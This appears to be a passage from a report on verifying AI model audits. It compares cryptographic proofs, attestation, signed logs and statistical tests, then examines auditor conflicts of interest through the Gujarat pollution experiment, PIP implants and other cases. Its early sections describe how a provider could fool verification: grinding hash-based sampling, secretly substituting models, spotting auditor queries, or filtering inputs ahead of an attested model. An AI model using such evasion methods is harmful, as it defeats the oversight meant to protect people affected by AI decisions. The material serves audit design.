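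Ordinary models use rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the chip and with how the server groups requests. FlashProve and Sable therefore prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. On two standard tests, its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. The company would have to serve the whole-number version, and the auditor should test that version for bias.

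### Proving only part of the calculation

Song proposes letting companies run their normal models and prove only randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, with an allowance for rounding. If half the pieces are wrong and the proof covers ten, the chance that all ten are right is one in 1,024.

This would be enough if the company had only one try. But the company's computer picks the pieces using a hash of its own records, which avoids needing an outsider for every proof. A cheat could keep changing an irrelevant number to get new selections, and would succeed after about 1,000 attempts. Song therefore uses 105 pieces from each of three groups. This cuts a cheat's chance of passing to one in 2^105 per attempt, so 2^64 attempts would give less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of success.

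At these settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would take 2,073 pieces instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much work. The method is also at an early stage. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds, under settings with a weaker guarantee.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that is much faster still. For a model with seven billion parameters, recording the calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system. However, the checker has to rely on weaker assumptions than those behind ordinary cryptography, about how easily it can tell different models' calculations apart.

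### Signed logs

A company can make its records hard to alter by including in each entry the hash of the one before. If someone deletes the entry for 3 March, every hash after it changes. The company also has to sign the latest hash and send it to an outsider, perhaps every night, because otherwise it could rewrite the whole log. Web browsers use public logs built on the same idea to check websites' certificates.

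This takes few resources and works for almost any record, such as approvals of model changes or the hash of the model in use each hour. But staff can sign a false entry, or leave something out without the log showing it. The 60 model changes without tickets in the accountant's example would be missing from a signed log too. Song makes a similar objection to signed receipts for AI answers, since the party that issues them is the one customers suspect of cheating.

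Logs are more convincing when the company can't choose what goes into them. Brundage and colleagues want tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation across a developer's whole infrastructure for AAL-4, their highest assurance level.

### Comparing the served model with the audited one

Auditors can also compare the answers customers get with those of the audited model. This needs no special hardware, but because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the auditor has to compare how often each answer appears. Brundage and colleagues include such statistical signatures at AAL-2.

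Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to a borderline question 70% of the time and a cheaper model 50% of the time. If the company has replaced the model completely, the auditor needs about 35 answers for an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest company. If the company uses the cheaper model for only one request in 20, the overall rate falls to 69%, and the auditor needs about 13,000. Better tests get more information from each answer, but smaller substitutions are always harder to detect.

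An honest company can also appear to have broken the rules. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers choose their own randomness settings and hidden instructions, usually without documenting them. Either could move the rate from 70% to 69%, so the auditor needs to know which settings the company is allowed to use.

The auditor also needs a reference to compare the provider's answers with. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) assumes full access to a faithful copy of the model, which suits open models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) instead builds fingerprints from a trusted service's answers, and its main benchmark covers 16 models. In either case, a dishonest provider that recognises the auditor's questions can send them to the model it claims to serve, so the questions should look like ordinary requests.

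### What a valid proof leaves open

None of these methods improves a bad test. South and colleagues say that a proven result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the bias test left out age, even a perfect proof of the score would not show whether the AI treated older applicants fairly.

A proof also covers only the model and the answers that come with it. The CV-screening company could run the audited model in secure hardware for employers who ask for attestation, and another model for everyone else. It could also add a simple program that removes applicants over 50 before their CVs reach the audited model. Every attestation would still be valid. An auditor has to examine the whole service to rule out such a filter, and also the rest of the company's computers to rule out hidden models.

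### What is on the market in 2026

| Method | What the reader still has to trust | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | The manufacturer, and whoever checked the program | The hardware is on sale; safety tests inside it are research |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the proving software | Research prototypes for large models |
| Signed logs | The company's honesty when it makes each entry | The technique is established; coverage of a whole AI developer is not |
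| Statistical comparison | The reference copy, and that the provider can't spot the test | Research methods that auditors can already try |

Secure environments are ordinary commercial products. Amazon sells them as Nitro Enclaves, Nvidia's H100 supports them, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute lets outsiders inspect the software that handles users' requests. Using them to protect the largest models is less mature. In 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a scheme in which a server releases decryption keys only to machines with the right measurements, but they called it "just a sketch", according to noze.

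Commercial proof of which model answered a request is at an even earlier stage. For now, noze says, a company's logs are the evidence it can show an auditor from a working service. Amazon Bedrock leaves request logging off by default, so a company that uses it and expects an audit next year needs to turn logging on now.

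## Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor

Cryptography can tie a test result to a particular model, but people still choose the test and judge the result. They usually work for a firm that the audited company picked and pays. Certifiers, accountants, notified bodies and New York's bias auditors all operate this way. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor.

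The audited company can renew the auditor's contract for the next year after a favourable report, or hire another auditor after a harsh one. It can also ask around before signing and choose whichever auditor seems most lenient.

### When leniency pays

Imagine an audit firm that makes a profit of £20,000 a year from the CV-screening company and expects to keep it for another five years, so the client is worth £100,000. This year the auditor finds that the tool rejects too many older applicants. If the report includes this, the company will hire somebody else. If the report leaves it out, there is a 5% chance that someone finds out, which would cost the audit firm £600,000 in fines and lost business. Leniency pays when:

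value of keeping the client > chance of getting caught × penalty

Here the client is worth £100,000 and the expected penalty is only £30,000. Honesty would pay better only if the chance of getting caught were above one in six, or the penalty above £2 million. Different rules change the figures:

| Change | Value of keeping the client | Expected penalty | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £100,000 | £30,000 | Leniency |
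| The auditor also sells the company advice, for another £30,000 profit a year | £250,000 | £30,000 | Leniency |
| The company has to change auditors in two years | £40,000 | £30,000 | Leniency, narrowly |
| Repeat checks raise the chance of getting caught to 20% | £100,000 | £120,000 | Honesty |
| A regulator picks the auditor every year | Nothing | £30,000 | Honesty |

These figures assume that the auditor is certain to lose the client after a harsh report. If the chance were only 25%, honesty would cost the auditor £25,000 on average, and would be the more profitable choice even without new rules. A company that would need months to explain its systems to a new auditor may well keep its current one despite a harsh report.

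The formula also leaves out the money an auditor saves by skipping the work. An auditor who has already decided on the conclusion doesn't need to run the tests, and can charge less than rivals who run them.

Auditors may also be lenient without meaning to be. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that is right, threats of punishment might have little effect. Duflo and colleagues tested whether changing the incentives would help.

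### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required outside audits of factories that could pollute heavily. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules looked strict in other respects. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be reapproved every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), which was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors presumably hadn't taken them.

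Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the factories at random and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for the work at an average factory. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000.
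3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' readings with the colleges' under both systems.

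| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between auditors and repeat checks in the share of all readings within the legal limit | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that repeat checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust, but repeat checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more soot and dust readings just below the limit than the repeat checks found.

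In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported more truthfully under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest auditors. The result is also good evidence against the idea that auditors can't help being biased.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction was 0.11 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

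The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator rarely closed a factory or cut off its power for slightly exceeding a limit, but it did so or threatened to in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to fear from honest reports. Likewise, a truthful audit of a hiring tool would change little if nobody acted on the result.

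### Which of the four changes mattered?

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, but there are some clues. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Auditors whose readings the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at factories under the old rules, perhaps because they realised someone might check those readings too.

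The changes also support one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win business. Even with random assignment, a fee of 15,000 rupees an audit would not have covered the cost of the samples.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the checkers might start colluding with the auditors. The new rules also did nothing about missing audits. Each year, between 26% and 36% of the factories in each group filed none, though some may have been exempt.

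Repeat checks would suit some AI audits. A second team could rerun the bias test on the CV-screening tool with the same applications, and use the model's hash to confirm that it had the same version. The company would have to keep that version available, because a repeat test two weeks later on an updated model might give a different result even if the first test was done correctly. An interview about a developer's safety culture is harder to repeat, because staff may have talked to one another since the first visit and may give different answers.

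### Credit ratings

Research on credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, also suggests that who pays affects the judgement. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one credit rating agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans and bonds). Duflo and colleagues report that the study found the agency's surveillance team more accurate than its more business-minded ratings team, and that the size of the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

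Neither study was a randomised experiment, so their evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. But the second supports the ISO/IEC rule that only people who took no part in an audit may decide whether to grant the certificate. The rule would help more if those people also had no sales targets.

### The breast implant case

A certifier can also miss a fraud without favouring its client, because the rules let it check the wrong things. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, acting as a notified body, audited PIP's quality system for the EU certification that the implants needed. About 300,000 women received the implants, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017).

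One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had her implants fitted in Germany in 2008. She had them removed after French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010. PIP had become insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud by reading PIP's delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the law on medical devices required of a notified body. The answers are in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017):

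- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records.
- If it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations, including deciding whether the certificate could stand.
- Its role existed to protect the patients who used the devices.
- National law decided whether patients could claim compensation from it.

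The court sent the question of whether TÜV was liable "firmly back to the national courts", as the barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*. A woman's chance of compensation could therefore depend on the country where she sued. DW wrongly reported that the court had found TÜV not liable.

The case shows that an audit based on the client's own records can fail because those records may describe a product the client doesn't sell. To discover this, PIP's auditors needed an unannounced visit, an implant from a hospital shelf or an invoice from a silicone supplier. For the CV-screening company, the equivalents would be a surprise request for last week's server logs, test applications sent through an employer's ordinary account, and a bill from the company that supplies the model.

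The EU replaced the old directive in 2017 with a regulation that requires unannounced audits of such manufacturers at least once every five years. That is an improvement, but a five-year gap is long for patients, and even longer given how quickly AI models change.

### Compliance software and fast reports

Many SOC 2 clients now use software that collects the evidence for the accountant. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that by late March 2026 an anonymous writer had accused Delve, an American start-up that sells such software, of producing identical audit reports and fabricating evidence of security controls. The writer also alleged that some audit conclusions existed before the audit period had ended.

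Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates. Its founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" that used fabricated claims and data taken out of context, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Several customers announced that they were moving to rivals, and the start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways with the company. Neither reaction proves the allegations, which remain in dispute.

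Carl Mayes of the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, raises a broader concern in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. He warns that some firms are "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms" without using the professional judgement that the standards require.

Software vendors can also make the conflict of interest worse. A vendor might promise customers a report within weeks and refer 50 of those customers a year to the same small audit firm, which earns £5,000 from each. If the auditor delays one report to investigate a missing log, the vendor may start recommending a faster firm, so the auditor risks losing £250,000 a year instead of £5,000. A buyer can ask a supplier how it found its auditor, and how many of the auditor's clients came through the same source.

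### Is reputation enough?

Some people think the market already solves the problem, because an audit firm sells credibility and won't risk its reputation for one client. A firm with 200 clients worth £100,000 each has £20 million at stake. If getting caught would lose it a quarter of them, a 5% chance of getting caught means an expected loss of £250,000, well over the £100,000 that one client is worth. By this reasoning, large firms should be stricter than small ones.

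Duflo and colleagues accept part of this. They expect auditors to have better incentives where a few large firms dominate, and they found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more. But they also see recent American history as a sign that even very concentrated markets need a regulator to keep reports reliable. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had a great deal to lose when it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, and it collapsed in 2002 after Enron's fraud came out.

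Reputation also keeps auditors strict only if their customers want strictness. An employer that could be sued over a biased hiring tool may want a demanding auditor. A seller that needs a certificate to get through a buyer's questionnaire wants a lenient one, and an auditor known for leniency will get its business. Gujarat's factories had no use for an accurate report. Until buyers refuse reports from lenient auditors, reputation could make audits worse.

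### Disclosure and bans on selling advice

The easiest remedy is to make auditors disclose their ties to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want this to be mandatory for audits of frontier developers. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI, so they would have to follow such rules too.

If an auditor discloses that it gets 40% of its income from the company it audits, readers know to be careful. But they can't tell how much less to trust the result, and if every available auditor depends on its clients' fees, there may be no better report to use instead. Disclosure is therefore most useful for exposing unusual ties, such as shares in the company or a large consulting contract.

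A ban on advising and auditing the same client goes further. In the earlier example, selling advice raised the value of the client from £100,000 to £250,000. Selling advice also leaves auditors judging their own suggestions. American law already restricts what auditors can sell to the public companies they audit, and ISO/IEC rules do the same for certifiers of AI management systems.

A start-up may object that the person who found a fault knows best how to fix it, and that the ban forces the start-up to pay a second firm to learn its system. That is a real cost, but auditors can reduce it by describing the fault and the evidence in detail. The ban's greater weakness is that it doesn't change the audit fee, and in the example a lenient auditor earned more even without any consulting.

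### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Compulsory rotation limits the future income that an auditor can lose by being strict. It also brings in a successor who may find what the last firm left out. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, argued for rotation when Congress reformed auditing in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it.

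Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same factory, and false reports were still common. An auditor near the end of a term may have little to gain from pleasing that factory, but may still want to be hired by others. Rotation also discards what an auditor has learned about a client. A firm that spends its first year learning how a frontier developer trains its models may do its best work in the third. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

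An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year may not want to annoy it, and a former employee of the developer who becomes an auditor may have to judge systems they built. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a waiting period, or cooling-off period, before people change jobs in either direction.

The main objection to a waiting period is that few people have the skills. If 60 experts each worked for three years between moves and then had to wait a year, about 15 of them would be unavailable at any time. A narrower rule would keep most of those 15 at work by letting a former employee of one developer audit another straight away, though the auditor might be tempted to be too lenient with a friend or too harsh on a rival.

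### Changing who pays

Even small changes to when an auditor is paid can help. In 2008 credit-rating agencies agreed with Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, to charge for their ratings upfront. An issuer that has already paid can't withhold the fee because it dislikes a rating, although it can still choose another agency next time.

With a levy, clients would no longer pay their auditors directly. If 200 sellers of hiring tools had combined sales of £400 million, a levy of 0.5% would raise £2 million, enough for 100 audits at £20,000 each. A seller with sales of £1 million would pay £5,000, and one with sales of £50 million would pay £250,000. Charging small sellers less would also address Desai's concern that an expensive process could shut out small developers. Large sellers would object that they were paying for their competitors' audits.

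Insurers could pay instead, but they would have little reason to look for harm that never leads to a claim. Non-profit auditors such as METR could rely on donations, but donors may also have views about AI companies, and donations are an uncertain source of money for audits that the law requires every year.

None of these arrangements is enough if the company still chooses the auditor, because even an auditor guaranteed a fee from a levy would want the company to choose it again.

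### Letting a regulator choose the auditor

Having a regulator assign the auditor removes that incentive, and the Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for this. The regulator can draw a firm at random from its list of qualified auditors, without needing to know which is best. It can do this in public if necessary, so that officials can't send a friendly auditor to a favoured company.

A company might reasonably object if the draw gave it an auditor who understood hiring software but not medical imaging, or one who had just left a competitor. It could be allowed to reject one auditor for a stated reason, but if it could reject several, it would in effect be choosing its own auditor again.

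Another objection to random assignment is that it gives auditors less reason to improve, since a careful firm would get as many assignments as a lazy one. Gujarat addressed this by paying auditors for accuracy, and a regulator could also give more assignments to firms whose results held up in repeat checks. For frontier developers, random assignment may have to wait until more firms can do a deep audit. If only two were on the list, a developer could probably guess which one it would get.

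### Making auditors liable

Liability raises the penalty for a bad audit and makes auditors consider harm to people who aren't their clients. It also gives injured people someone to sue, which matters most when the manufacturer has gone bankrupt, as PIP had.

However, damages can be larger than an auditor could pay. If all 300,000 women had won the €40,000 that Schmitt claimed, the total would have been €12 billion. Careful auditors might refuse to work on dangerous products, or agree to check so little that nobody could blame them for anything. Small auditors might ignore the risk, since a firm with £200,000 can't lose £600,000. In the earlier example, even a 20% chance of getting caught would then cost such a firm only £40,000 on average, less than the client is worth.

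A legislature could require auditors to carry insurance. It could also cap their liability for honest mistakes at several times the audit fee, with no cap if they knew a report was false. The cap would leave some victims without full compensation, but without it, firms might be unwilling to do audits at all.

### A supervisor for auditors

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that decides who can audit American public companies, and inspects, investigates and fines those auditors. In its 2025 inspections, the PCAOB found significantly fewer cases of auditors lacking enough evidence for their opinions than in 2024, according to the Journal of Accountancy. That is encouraging, though it doesn't prove that the inspections caused the improvement.

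The PCAOB doesn't oversee SOC 2 reports. Instead, accounting firms enrolled in the AICPA's programme must have a peer review every three years (AICPA, *Peer Review Summary*, 2025). A firm normally picks and pays its own reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as the auditor. Accreditation bodies oversee certifiers, but other AI audits may have no supervisor.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public studies of audit quality, which could begin before any law passes. The non-profit could fill the gaps in the White House Accord by defining who counts as independent.

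The industry might capture such a body. Its inspectors would probably come from audit firms and hope to return to them, and developers would lobby over its budget. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the readings were a different class of auditor and could not compete for the same factories, so they had less reason to protect the firms they checked. An AI supervisor could likewise use university researchers for repeat tests, if the developer being examined didn't fund their laboratory. It could also publish how often each audit firm's results failed a repeat check, so outsiders would notice if the supervisor stopped finding problems.

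The supervisor would also compete with auditors for staff. If only 40 people in a country could examine a frontier developer in depth and the supervisor hired eight, the pool of available auditors would shrink by a fifth. Audits of ordinary products are easier to check. If a bias audit costs £20,000 and repeating its main test costs £10,000, checking one audit in five adds £2,000 to the average cost, or 10%. A legislature could start now by requiring these checks for hiring tools, where a second team can rerun the test in a few days, and leave the harder question of who should pay for frontier audits until more people can do them.
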